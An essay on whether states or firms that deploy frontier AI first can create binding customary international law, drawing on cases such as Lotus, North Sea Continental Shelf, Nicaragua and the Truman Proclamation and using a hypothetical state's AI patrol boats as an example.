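# Can deploying frontier AI first create binding international law?

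## How unwritten international law forms

States and companies often use a technology before any international rule covers it. For example, an army might field a weapon that picks its own targets, or a company might copy a large part of the public web to train a language model. If no government stops them, a lawyer may argue ten years later that the conduct is lawful because it was done openly and nobody objected. Diplomats call this tactic a fait accompli: a state acts before others have agreed, expecting them to accept the result. The few states and firms that lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, have many chances to try it.

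Whether the lawyer is right depends mostly on customary international law, or custom for short. Custom is unwritten law that grows out of what states do and what they take the law to be, and it binds states that never signed anything. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, lists custom alongside treaties among the sources of law the court applies.

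The main official guide to finding a customary rule comes from the International Law Commission (2022), the UN body that codifies and develops international law. The Commission worked on the subject for six years, adopted sixteen conclusions in 2018 and later published them with commentaries in its yearbook. The conclusions are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly's December 2018 resolution, *Identification of customary international law* (2018), only "took note" of them, which is weaker than endorsing them. But governments had commented on the drafts, and international courts give the Commission's findings particular weight.

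### Two elements, each with its own proof

A customary rule requires a general practice that states accept as law. State practice is what states do and say through any branch of government, including statutes, court judgments, diplomatic notes and troop movements. The International Law Commission expressly includes the deployment of certain weapons. Other states must know of the practice, so a programme does not count while it is secret. Companies' conduct is not state practice, though a government's response to it can be.

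The second element, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, is the acceptance that law requires, permits or forbids the practice. Believing that the practice is convenient or polite is not enough. For example, governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks international law requires it.

The International Law Commission requires separate evidence for each element, the practice and its acceptance as law. One document can serve as evidence of both, as when a national court grants a foreign state immunity and explains that international law requires it to. But the practice alone is not enough to infer that states accept it as law. Otherwise every widespread habit would become law, and states would have reason to worry that their routine conduct could bind them.

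Even a long, unbroken practice can fail to create a legal right. In a 1960 case, Portugal claimed a right to move troops and armed police across Indian territory between its enclaves there. It had done so many times, and argued that Britain, and later India, had always given permission. The ICJ found no such right, because Portugal had needed to ask for permission and, by asking, had accepted that it could be refused.

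Acceptance must also come both from the states that engage in the practice and from those in a position to react to it. The lawyer's argument is weak on this point, because the deploying state's confidence in its own conduct does little to establish acceptance, and other states' silence counts only if the circumstances called for a reaction and they were able to give one. The International Law Commission considers conduct more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it burdens a state or runs against its clear interests. But a state would deploy a profitable or militarily useful AI system whatever it thought of the law, so deployment alone is weak evidence of legal belief.

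### How much practice, and for how long

A practice is general when it is consistent and sufficiently widespread and representative. The International Law Commission does not specify how many states must take part. Not every state has to, but the participants should reflect the different regions and interests at stake. They should also include the specially affected states, meaning those particularly involved in the activity or most likely to be affected by a rule on it. For example, a rule on navigation needs the practice of coastal states and of the states whose flags the ships fly.

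The usual standard for consistency comes from the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), in which West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the seabed between them. Denmark and the Netherlands relied on equidistance, a method that draws the boundary at equal distance from the two coasts. A 1958 convention prescribed this method where the parties had not agreed on a boundary and no special circumstances justified another line. West Germany had not ratified the convention, so Denmark and the Netherlands had to show, among other things, that the method had become custom and bound West Germany anyway.

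In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, Denmark and the Netherlands failed to show that a treaty rule had become custom. The judges held that this can happen in a short time only if state practice, including that of specially affected states, is "both extensive and virtually uniform" and shows a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. The court discounted several of the examples because the states concerned were parties to the convention, or soon would be, and were presumably just applying it.

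State practice can be virtually uniform despite some lapses, but not if states follow conflicting patterns. In 1951 the ICJ refused to recognise a ten-mile limit as a general rule of international law because some states had adopted it and others had adopted different limits.

The time requirement is easier to meet. The ICJ ruled only eleven years after the 1958 convention, and it held that a short period does not in itself rule out a new custom. The International Law Commission accordingly sets no minimum duration, though it rejects "instant custom", so some time has to pass. The speed of AI development therefore does not by itself prevent custom from forming, and disagreement among governments is a more likely obstacle.

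### The Lotus presumption

So far this section has covered how new rules form, but a first mover may not need one, for a reason that goes back to the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck and sank the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ.

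France argued that Turkey needed a rule giving it jurisdiction over a French officer for an act on a French ship. Turkey replied that it was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, reasoning that the rules binding states come from their own will and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". France also argued that practice had established a prohibition, since states other than the flag state hardly ever prosecuted in collision cases. The Court answered that this showed only that states had often abstained, not that they had felt a duty to do so. The requirement of *opinio juris*, a sense of legal duty, thus favoured the state that had acted.

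The same judgment limits the presumption by barring a state from exercising its power inside another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A government therefore starts out free to train and run an AI system at home, but it needs a permissive rule to use one for searches or seizures abroad.

Lawyers have disputed the presumption since the day of the judgment. The judges split evenly and the President's casting vote decided the case, although one of the six dissenters disagreed with the majority only on a narrower point about the Turkish penal code. Judge Loder, a former President of the court, attacked the principle itself. He objected that the majority's view allowed states to do anything that no treaty or custom forbade, which he thought contrary to the spirit of a law that rests on general consensus. He believed the ban on applying criminal law to foreigners for acts abroad followed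 directly from the independence of states, so nobody had to prove it as a custom.

Whether older principles such as sovereignty already cover new conduct is also the central question for AI. If they do, a first mover has fewer gaps to exploit than the absence of AI-specific rules would suggest.

The case can also be read more narrowly, because the agreement between France and Turkey asked which principles Turkey had violated, if any, and that wording partly determines the answer. The judges added, however, that the nature of international law led them to the same starting point. The debate continues, and Kentaro Wani (和仁, 2026) has begun re-examining the judgment in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*. He describes the principle as residual, meaning that a state's sovereignty operates where international law contains neither a prohibition nor a permission.

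The presumption that states may do what international law does not prohibit survives as a working assumption. The International Law Commission noted that its conclusions do not require a state to point to a right where nothing prohibits its action. A first mover therefore often needs only the absence of a prohibition. The uniformity standard makes a customary ban harder to establish, because its supporters must show close to uniform abstention, and a few important states can prevent that by continuing the practice. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ found that many states wanted a specific ban on using the weapons, but the continuing practice of deterrence hampered its emergence.

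States can easily lose this kind of freedom, however. They later reversed the outcome for collisions through the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which confined such prosecutions to the flag state and the accused person's own state.

### Three different results

Acting first can lead to a permissive rule, a weakened prohibition or a new duty. Each requires different evidence, and many loose arguments about AI come from proving one and claiming another. A hypothetical example shows how they differ.

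Suppose that a state called Norland sends out crewless, AI-controlled patrol boats to follow foreign merchant ships on the high seas and predict which carry contraband. Suppose too that no existing rule, general or specific, prohibits machines from following ships at a safe distance. Under the Lotus presumption, Norland needs no other state's permission to begin.

**A permissive rule** gives states a right to act, which others must tolerate. Norland does not have such a right yet. It is free to follow other states' ships with its boats, but those states are free to reroute their ships or send escorts to crowd the boats out, so long as they break no other rule. If, over fifteen years, many states run such boats and claim a right to do so, and the shipping states come to treat that claim as correct in law, then a flag state that obstructs the boats will be breaking the law. Norland will then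 have a right that it could not have gained by sailing alone.

**A weakened prohibition** is an existing ban that has narrowed, acquired an exception or fallen away. Suppose Norland's boats start connecting to the ships' computers by radio and searching the cargo records. An existing rule may forbid this, because ships on the high seas answer only to their flag state, apart from certain special cases. The Permanent Court of International Justice remarked in the Lotus case that even a warship at the scene of a collision could not send an officer aboard a foreign vessel to take evidence. If searching by radio exercises the same power, Norland's searches initially breach the rule.

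An unwritten rule can survive repeated breaches. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ held that courts should generally treat conduct inconsistent with a rule as a breach of it, not as the sign of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule. So if Norland denies the searches, or says that the captains consented, it strengthens the prohibition. The prohibition weakens only if Norland and many other states openly claim that the law now allows automated searches, and the flag states accept the claim. A government that wants to change a rule therefore has to say so, which invites protest.

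**A new duty** requires states to do something or to refrain from it. After a near miss, Norland begins to send each flag state a log of everything the AI system recorded about its ships, and other operators do the same. If they do so out of courtesy or to reassure insurers, the practice creates no legal duty, just as rolling out red carpets creates none. If they do so because they believe the law requires it, and flag states demand the logs as a legal right, a customary duty may form. That duty would bind Norland, even if it meant the log only as a gesture, as well as states that have not yet built a boat of this kind.

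By "lawful", the lawyer could therefore mean that no rule ever forbade the conduct, that an old ban now has an exception, or that other states must tolerate it. The second and third claims need custom to support them, though the first may not.

### Treaties, subsequent practice and non-binding norms

Norland and its neighbours might prefer a written treaty. A treaty as such binds only the states that consent to it, but it can also contribute to custom. According to the International Law Commission, a treaty rule can record an existing custom, give firm shape to one still emerging, or prompt a new general practice that states then accept as law.

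That last process is hard to prove, for the same reason the Danish and Dutch case failed. If twenty states sign a treaty on patrol boats and then obey it, this mostly shows that they keep their treaties. It is better evidence if a state outside the treaty follows the same rule and gives no other explanation. Even many similar treaties are ambiguous evidence, since states may sign them because no general rule exists.

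Subsequent practice resembles custom, but it is conduct by a treaty's parties that shows their agreement on what the treaty means. The Commission finished a companion set of conclusions on it in 2018, and the UN General Assembly's legal committee approved the resolutions on both subjects without a vote. Suppose Norland and its neighbours have a treaty that forbids "boarding" one another's ships. If all of them search ships' computers by radio for years, and all treat this as something other than boarding, their conduct is evidence of how to read the word. Because this conduct affects obligations only through the treaty, it creates none for states outside it.

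A non-binding norm is a shared expectation about conduct, and breaching it does not break the law. A state that ignores one may damage its reputation or lose the cooperation of others, but it owes no legal reparation. Voluntary AI principles and most General Assembly resolutions are non-binding in this sense. A resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can provide evidence of what states believe the law to be, or wording against which later practice can be measured. The International Law Commission accepts that an inquiry into custom may start from such a text and then look for matching conduct.

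How governments label a norm can also keep it from becoming law. Practice that would otherwise support a legal rule may not count if states say at the time that no such rule exists. If Norland and the other operators announce a "voluntary commitment" to share their logs, it will be harder to argue later that they shared them out of legal duty.

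## The view that acting first can make law

Unless other states come to accept Norland's patrols as lawful, Norland can't gain a right that they must respect. But it has to start patrolling before they accept the patrols. When Norland sends the first boat, no rule yet entitles it to do so, so it can hardly believe that one does. If practice counted only when the acting state already held that belief, no new custom could ever begin.

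### How a custom starts

Judge Manfred Lachs disagreed with the majority in the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Lachs*, he wrote that it was a fiction to suppose that the states that begin a practice think the law already obliges them to. He thought a rule could begin with "voluntary, unilateral acts" by a state that confidently expects others to acquiesce or do the same, or with a treaty that more and more states join. In his view, the sense of legal duty comes later, as states respond to one another.

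States' motives change as a rule develops. The dispute was about the continental shelf, the fairly shallow seabed between a coast and the point where the ocean floor drops away. Lachs thought some states had first accepted the shelf rules because they found them useful, others because they expected a text drafted within the United Nations to become general law, and that many more had followed because they believed it already was.

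Lachs concluded that courts should presume from a general practice that states accept it as law, rather than demand proof of each state's motive. The other side would then have to show contradictory practice or a lack of acceptance. The majority disagreed, and the International Law Commission's conclusions follow the majority. Lachs's rule of proof therefore does not prevail, but his account of how custom starts does not depend on that rule.

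He also wanted the law to keep pace with the events it regulates. His example was the first satellites, which passed over other states without their permission and drew no protest from them. But he held that one state, or a few, can no longer make a general rule by fiat. States from every continent, with different political and economic systems, have to take part.

Lachs measured participation against the states with an interest in the subject. Only 39 states had joined the 1958 continental shelf convention, but 26 states had no coast, 44 had become independent since the signing, and about 70 were exploring or exploiting shelves. Applied to AI, this method would give very different answers depending on whether the interested states are only those that build the systems or also those affected by them.

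### Rapid change and unequal power

Michael Scharf, an American law professor and former State Department lawyer, has built a theory around the speed that Lachs noticed. Scharf (2010), in *Seizing the Grotian Moment*, used the term "Grotian moment" for a turning point at which new customary rules emerge unusually fast, after Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch scholar often called the father of international law. Scharf (2024), in *Will Climate Change Be the Next Grotian Moment?*, adds a context of fundamental change as a third factor alongside practice and *opinio juris*. This context allows custom to form faster and on less practice than usual. Scharf (2014), in *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law*, writes that new technology and new means of warfare can both supply it. AI is an obvious candidate on this definition.

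His model case is the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Four states negotiated the tribunal's charter and nineteen others joined it. In December 1946, sixteen months after Japan's surrender, the UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the tribunal's principles. Several courts have since treated them as custom, despite the little practice behind them. In each of his cases an international court or a widely supported resolution confirmed the new rule, so even in a Grotian moment the first mover does not create the rule alone.

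Scharf's most contestable example is the right the United States claimed after the attacks of September 2001 to use force against armed groups in countries unable or unwilling to suppress them. At first no other state made this claim, and the ICJ kept to a narrower view of self-defence. Scharf believes the law changed in November 2015, when the Security Council unanimously condemned the Islamic State group after attacks on a Russian airliner and on Paris, though he concedes that the resolution gave no new legal authority for force. If the law did change, here too it changed when more states had a stake in the claim, many years after the United States first made it.

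Unequal power also affects whose practice becomes law. Byers (2001), in *Power, Obligation, and Customary International Law*, compares the United States with Tuvalu, a Pacific state of 10,600 people. Both have the same formal access to lawmaking, but the United States acts on far more subjects and so produces far more practice. Byers quotes the jurist Charles de Visscher, who likened custom to a road forming across vacant land, with heavier users leaving deeper footprints. In 1987, the lawyer Michael Reisman advised the United States to put more effort into custom and less into treaties and international organisations, because it has more influence where procedures are informal.

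Byers argued earlier that *opinio juris* restrains powerful states, because a state's conduct counts only if the state believes the law already requires it. Lachs rejected that requirement for the state that acts first. If he was right, only other states' reactions can restrain powerful states, and those other states may not be able to react freely. Byers recalls that Yemen lost $70 million in annual American aid after it voted against the 1990 Security Council resolution on the Gulf War, and he expects other developing states to hesitate before casting similar votes. The resolutions that Scharf treats as confirmation may therefore reflect pressure as well as agreement.

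### Practice and published policy for autonomous weapons

Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, have given governments advice that fits this view. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. A robot might first point out a threat and wait for a soldier to fire, then fire unless the soldier vetoed it, and later ask for approval only when it predicted significant civilian harm. They thought the rules should develop just as gradually.

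Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to act before international expectations settled on either a ban or almost no limits. They wanted it to say publicly that the existing law of war applies, explain how it reviews new weapons, and invite other states to comment and share their experience. This meant resisting the military's habit of secrecy, since states cannot converge on standards they know nothing about. They did not assume that bans on useful weapons always fail. Bans on submarines and military aircraft gave way to rules on their use, but the ban on poison gas largely held.

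A year later, Anderson and Waxman set out a fuller plan with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). The paper proposed work at three levels. Governments would publish their general policies, as the US Defense Department had done in 2012. Manufacturers and armed forces would turn the policies into designs, tests and operating procedures. Eventually, states would write the standards on which they had already converged into an international instrument. The paper warned that holding formal treaty talks too early would lock governments into rigid positions.

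This plan gives practice a more modest role than Scharf does. Anderson and his co-authors believe that existing law does not forbid autonomy as such, so a state needs no new permission to field these weapons. Practice and published policy would instead specify the duties of using them, perhaps including a human override, and would make a ban less likely. A state that acted first would gain influence over the limits on its own conduct only by announcing limits it was prepared to keep.

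### The Truman Proclamation

The best evidence that a unilateral claim can become law comes from claims to the seabed. By 1945 companies could drill for oil offshore, and countries rebuilding after the war needed the oil. According to Scharf, the law before then allowed any state to exploit the seabed beyond another state's territorial waters. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts as its own, "subject to its jurisdiction and control".

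Truman justified the claim with reasons that any coastal state could use. He called it reasonable and just for "the contiguous nation" to have jurisdiction over these resources, because developing them would take cooperation from the shore, the shelf was an extension of the land, and the deposits often continued ones within the country's territory. He added that a coastal state had to watch activity off its shores for its own protection. He also limited the claim. The waters above the shelf remained high seas, open to shipping, and the United States would settle boundaries with its neighbours "in accordance with equitable principles".

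Other governments took up the idea quickly. *Truman proclamations* (Dunlap, 2021) describes a chain reaction of maritime claims around the world. According to Scharf, nobody protested, and within five years half of all coastal states had made similar claims to their shelves. The International Law Commission then put the idea into draft articles. The American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA, 1952) noted that the draft agreed with Truman's thesis but set no definite outer limit to the shelf.

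In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted the Convention on the Continental Shelf, which made the coastal state's rights exclusive. States joining it could enter reservations to exclude or modify particular provisions for themselves. They could do this for Article 6, which contained the equidistance rule for boundaries, but not for the first three articles, which defined the shelf and the coastal state's rights over it.

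By 1964 West Germany was clearly treating the basic right in Truman's claim as law. That January it had not ratified the convention, which was not yet in force, but it proclaimed exclusive rights over its own shelf, citing "the development of general international law" and recent state practice. In a memorandum that July, the government admitted that lawyers and states had long denied such rights, but said that the opposite view had come to prevail. It added that nobody had challenged the proclamation. West Germany stood to gain from this position, so its statement is weaker evidence than an admission against its interests.

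In 1969, the International Court of Justice treated the two parts of the convention differently. It found that Truman's proclamation, though not the first of its kind, soon came to be seen as the starting point of continental shelf law, and that its main doctrine had prevailed over all others. Because the convention allowed no reservations to its first three articles, the judges inferred that states in 1958 saw those articles as reflecting custom that was established or "at least emergent".

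Equidistance had weaker origins. A committee of experts proposed it in 1953 when asked about boundaries in territorial waters, and warned that it would sometimes produce an inequitable result. The International Law Commission adopted it hesitantly. Denmark and the Netherlands could cite about fifteen boundaries drawn by this method, but the judges saw no evidence that any state had used it because it believed the law required it. They held instead that neighbours must agree on their boundaries in accordance with equitable principles, as Truman had announced in 1945.

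Scharf reads the judgment as confirming that the proclamation quickly produced binding custom. But the judges limited their findings to the boundary rule, and the basic right was not in dispute because both sides relied on it. Thirteen years had also passed between the proclamation and the convention. The case is strong evidence that a unilateral claim can start a rule, but it does not show that the rule can become binding almost instantly.

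### Why other states accepted the claim

The White House published Truman's claim as a news release, *President Truman's Proclamations on U.S. Policy Concerning Natural Resources of Sea Bed* (1945), so other governments knew what they could copy or oppose. Truman also claimed a right and gave reasons for it. If American companies had simply started drilling further out, other states could have seen this as an ordinary use of the old freedom to exploit the seabed, and the drilling would have supported the rule that Truman wanted to replace.

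Most importantly, every coastal state could make the same claim and benefit from it. Even a country without drilling rigs gained, because an exclusive right kept foreign companies away until it was ready to drill. Shipping nations kept their freedom of navigation, while landlocked states lost a freedom that few of them could have used.

Equidistance was just as public and available to everyone. But the states that used it had not claimed that the law required it, and it clearly disadvantaged some states. On a coast that curves inward, as Germany's does, equidistance lines converge and reduce the middle state's share. This suggests that publicity alone is not enough to make law. The claim of right and the spread of benefits probably mattered more, though one comparison cannot prove what caused the difference.

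### What this predicts for AI

On this view, an AI practice can become customary law if a government publicly claims a legal right to it, in terms that any state could adopt, and states from different regions then adopt or accept the practice. Norland's patrols could gain legal protection this way, but not if Norland kept the programme secret or sent out the boats without claiming any right to do so.

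The continental shelf precedent, however, makes the case for AI look stronger than it is. A permission to use frontier AI benefits mainly the few states that have it. Other states would have to tolerate the conduct and would get little in return, so they have less reason to copy the claim than coastal states had in 1945. Custom should therefore form more easily around AI systems that are cheap and widespread, and around claims that protect a state rather than permit it to act on others. For example, a claim that every state may exclude foreign AI agents from its government networks would resemble Truman's, because a country needs no advanced AI of its own to benefit.

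The view would be weakened if many states copied a public claim of this kind for fifteen or twenty years without protest, and courts and governments still treated the practice as mere habit. It would also be weakened if states copied the conduct but kept denying that any legal right was involved, because Lachs's account depends on imitation eventually producing legal conviction. If a secret or unexplained deployment failed to create law, that would not count against the view.

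Scharf's version is harder to test. He picks out Grotian moments after a court or a resolution has confirmed the rule, so his list leaves out bold claims that failed. He also accepts that the label has no legal consequences of its own. A fair test for AI would require naming in advance a particular claim, the states that would have to accept it, and the date by which they should have accepted it.

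## The view that deployment alone cannot make law

Lawyers who take this view agree with Lachs that one state's act can start a new custom, but they deny that the act can change the law by itself, however often the state repeats it. They rely mainly on a judgment about American support for rebels in Nicaragua.

### Breaking a rule and claiming a new one

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Other governments had also been helping rebels abroad, so in 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether states had acquired a general right to support a foreign opposition whose cause seemed worthy. It found no such right, because states had not claimed one to justify their conduct.

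The judges distinguished the political reasons for intervening from the legal ones. American officials had objected to Nicaragua's ideology, arms and foreign policy, but had not argued that these gave the United States a legal right to intervene. Their legal case was collective self-defence, meaning help for another state under attack, which the ban on force already allows. The court held that it had no authority to attribute to states legal views they had not put forward.

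The judges did accept that customary law may begin to change if a state relies on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" and other states share the claim in principle.

A state that breaks a rule therefore has an awkward choice. If it defends itself under the existing law, it confirms the rule, whether or not the defence succeeds. Norland would do this by saying that the captains consented. If the state instead claims a new right, it more or less admits that the old law did not permit its conduct, and it gives every other government a specific claim to reject.

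This account also deals with Lachs's puzzle about how custom can begin, because the first state only has to claim a right, not believe it already has one.

Lawyers often support this view with the Latin maxim *ex injuria jus non oritur*, or "rights do not arise from wrongs". Taken literally, the maxim would rule out most changes to customary prohibitions, because the practice that changes them usually begins with a breach. A more careful version is that a breach contributes nothing to new custom unless other states accept the justification for it.

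The maxim also has a basis in fairness. If conduct alone could make law, the states most able to ignore a rule would also have the most power to change it. In 1949 Britain defended its minesweeping in Albanian waters partly as a way of securing evidence for an international tribunal. The court called the right of intervention Britain claimed "the manifestation of a policy of force" and added that only the most powerful states would be able to use it. It later quoted this passage in the Nicaragua case.

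### Tolerance out of convenience

A practice can go unopposed and still not become law. In January 1949 Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician wanted over a military rebellion, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia decided that his alleged offence was political, which would entitle him to asylum, and claimed that its decision bound Peru. It relied partly on a custom among Latin American states, citing many cases in which embassies had granted asylum and local governments had respected it.

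The International Court of Justice (1950) found that Colombia had not shown that embassies granted asylum in these cases by exercising a right to classify the offence, or that local governments respected that right out of duty "and not merely for reasons of political expediency". It also found many contradictions in the practice and in the official statements about it.

Colombia also wanted Peru to let Haya de la Torre leave the country safely. The judges accepted that embassies commonly asked for safe passage straight after granting asylum. But ambassadors do not want to house refugees for long, and governments are often glad to see opponents leave. These shared interests explained the practice, so the judges saw no legal duty behind it.

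A country might similarly let an ally run AI surveillance from its territory because it wants the intelligence or wants to avoid a quarrel. Either motive would explain its tolerance without any belief about the law. A state claiming that a custom exists would need better evidence, such as a public statement that the ally was entitled to operate there.

### Force against armed groups abroad

The long dispute over strikes on armed groups in other countries is a good test of this view, because powerful states have repeatedly carried out such strikes and some have claimed a legal right to do so. The UN Charter bans force between states, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the court accepted that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands to carry out sufficiently serious violence, but not if it only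 gives rebels weapons. The ruling left unclear what a state could do if attacked by a group that no other state had sent.

Some governments answer that the victim may strike the group on another state's territory without that state's consent if it is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attacks. According to *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2017), Israel was the first to argue this, over Lebanon in the 1970s, and the Security Council denounced its interventions. The United States took up the argument in the 1990s, but in 2001 it and Britain instead justified going to war in Afghanistan by citing the Taliban government's support for al-Qaeda.

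From 2002 the United States also used armed drones to kill suspected militants in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia. Drones keep the attacker's pilots out of danger, but they do not change the legal question of when a state may use force on another state's territory. The same would be true if an AI system flew the drone and chose the target. These campaigns are poor evidence of a new custom. For years American officials would not openly confirm the strikes in Pakistan, and other states cannot accept a legal claim that nobody has made to them. Where a local government had secretly agreed to a strike, the United States needed no new legal right to carry it out.

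The air campaign against the Islamic State group in Syria is much better evidence, because several governments gave written legal reasons. In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that Syria "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". Syria was fighting the group but had failed to defeat it. Corten (2016) points out in *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test* that the United States never asked for Syria's consent. Even Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and the test's best-known academic advocate, thinks a victim state should normally try to get consent.

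### Who accepted the claim

Corten counted fifteen states that took part in the bombing of Syria. Only four, the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey, expressly used the "unwilling or unable" argument at the United Nations. Germany argued more narrowly that Syria had lost effective control of the territory from which the group attacked. France cited self-defence without explaining how it applied, and the Arab members of the coalition offered the UN no legal argument.

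Some supporters had changed their positions quickly. In October 2014 Canada's foreign minister told parliament that Canada had no legal basis for operating in Syria, yet five months later Canada sent the Security Council a letter adopting the American position. Corten suspects that politics, rather than legal conviction, explains the change. His suspicion may be a little harsh, since governments can change their legal views in good faith, but nothing in the law had obviously changed in those five months.

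In *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, Deeks and a co-author see a growing number of states accepting that force may be lawful against a non-state group when the state it operates from is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. An October 2016 survey counted ten explicit and three implicit supporters, with four states opposed. Brunnée and Toope reviewed the same material and found only five supporters, one of them doubtful.

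Britain was the doubtful case. Its prime minister had used the phrase twice in public, but its three letters to the Security Council did not use it. In January 2017 its attorney general said that "a number of" states had confirmed the test, and cited the survey. The survey had already counted Britain as a supporter, so a count of this kind can grow without any government committing itself.

Opposition was wider, though often less specific. Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador objected to the strikes in Syria, although Russia had used the same argument for its operations in the Caucasus. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, declared in 2016 that the Charter's self-defence article "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted", but did not mention the test by name. Mexico (2025) explicitly rejected the test in a position paper, without exception, and called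 force based on it illegal.

In the November 2015 resolution that Scharf relies on, the Security Council called on states to take "all necessary measures" against the Islamic State group. But it added that these measures had to comply with international law, and it did not mention self-defence. Corten considers the omission significant because the Council had mentioned self-defence in 2001, after the attacks on the United States. The resolution left states free to keep disagreeing about which measures were lawful.

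### How scholars read the silence

Most governments took no position on the American argument. Deeks presumed that the Arab states bombing Syria were relying on the same theory as the United States, but admitted that they had not stated one clearly. A critic at the law blog Opinio Juris, in *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the "Unwilling or Unable" Test?* (2014), replied that a legal view a state keeps to itself cannot count as *opinio juris*. The Nicaragua judgment supports the critic.

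Later events also count against Deeks's inference. In December 2015 Turkey defended a military presence in Iraq by referring to threats from areas "beyond the reach of the Iraqi Government". The Arab League, whose members included states that had bombed Syria, condemned the incursion as a violation of Iraqi sovereignty and demanded an immediate withdrawal. The League may have had political reasons, but states that had accepted a general right would not normally respond this way.

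Corten thinks the states that stayed out of the fighting had little to accept. The intervening governments did not raise self-defence in Security Council debates for a year after the first strikes. Syria had warned beforehand that it would treat uninvited action as aggression, but it too made no formal protest for about a year. Mexico adds a practical explanation for other states' silence. The letters in which states report self-defence are public but hard to find, nobody circulates them to all UN members, and small missions lack the staff to search for them.

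In February 2021 Mexico held an informal meeting of Security Council members and other states to discuss the problem. According to Mexico's *Chair's summary of the Arria-formula meeting of the Security Council* (2021), thirty-three other states spoke, and most thought that silence should not count as acquiescence in claims of self-defence. The states did not agree on the test. A day later the United States bombed Iraqi militias in Syria, as Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) recounts.

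Danae Azaria directs a research project on state silence at University College London. In *State silence in international law*, Azaria (2026) told European governments' legal advisers that silence cannot mean acceptance when the acting states contradict one another, because nobody can tell which claim a silent state would be accepting. Inconsistent claims therefore "preserve the law as it is". Over Syria, a silent government might have been agreeing with the American argument, the narrower German one or France's unexplained one.

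Azaria also asks for stronger evidence when a claim would change a *jus cogens* rule, one so fundamental that states cannot exempt themselves from it by treaty. The ban on force is one of these rules, and it can change only if the international community of states as a whole recognizes the change. Azaria would look for something like a General Assembly debate with universal participation, in which a broad and representative group of states made the same detailed legal claim. This standard would apply to a claimed right to strike first because an AI system predicted an attack, but not to a claimed right to copy foreign data.

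### Why the law is still disputed

The law has probably changed in part. Brunnée and Toope reject the test, but they find wide acceptance since 2001 that a state may defend itself against attacks by armed groups. States have not settled when this allows them to use force in a country that is not responsible for the attack. Mexico disputes even the right to self-defence against armed groups, insisting that some state must be responsible for the attack.

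The two sides also disagree about what the test's supporters must prove. Noam Lubell, another scholar of the law on force, regards the test as a limit within the old requirement that self-defence be necessary, since force is not a last resort if the local government will deal with the threat. On his reading, supporters do not have to prove a new right. Brunnée and Toope agree that the test belongs under necessity, but they object that supporters also use it to drop the requirement of a link between the group and the state being bombed. If Brunnée and Toope are right, the change is large and needs wide support.

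Support for the "unwilling or unable" test is hard to win because the test benefits states unevenly. Every coastal state could copy Truman's claim to the continental shelf and gain from it, but under this test a weak state that sincerely tries to suppress an armed group would have to consent to foreign strikes or suffer them anyway. The test's limits are also uncertain. The Lieber Institute's *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable* notes that one can read the official American account as allowing force to continue even after the local government becomes able and willing to act.

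No authority has resolved the matter. Corten found no ICJ judgment that used the formula. Mexico has repeatedly asked the UN committee on the Charter to discuss it. The committee works by consensus, and Mexico complains that a few states, all of which have invoked the formula, keep the subject off its agenda. Mexico and Brazil were still pressing a revised proposal when the United Nations (2026) published the committee's latest report.

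### Can a rule die of disuse?

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and interest, may find this argument irrelevant. Mexico counted at least 78 times since 2021 that states had invoked the Charter's self-defence article. If states keep bombing without legal consequences, a realist will see little value in insisting that they have made no new law. On this view, a rule that states break for long enough loses its force, even if no one has announced a replacement.

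Defenders of the view accept that a rule can lapse this way (desuetude), but they set a high threshold. In the Nicaragua case, the court recognised the ban on intervention as custom even though breaches were "not infrequent". The test was whether states generally treated them as breaches. The ban on force remains law under that test, since governments that use force normally write to the Security Council to explain why an exception covers them. Azaria warns that repeated and widespread violations without objection may eventually end a rule, but she sees no evidence that the ban on force is close to ending.

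However, nobody has fixed the threshold. The United Nations' International Law Commission said in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) that it had not dealt systematically with how customary rules change or end. The realist is also right that a rule can formally remain in force while giving little protection to people being bombed.

The 78 letters suggest that a widening self-defence exception is a more immediate danger to the ban than disuse. States that invoke self-defence confirm that the ban exists, but they may gradually widen the exception until the ban forbids very little. If a prohibition lapsed, the states that had broken it would be free to act, but they would not have gained a permissive rule.

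### What would defeat this view

More strikes would not refute the view, and neither would a General Assembly resolution adopting the "unwilling or unable" test by a large and representative majority. If the law then changed, it would be because states had accepted a claim.

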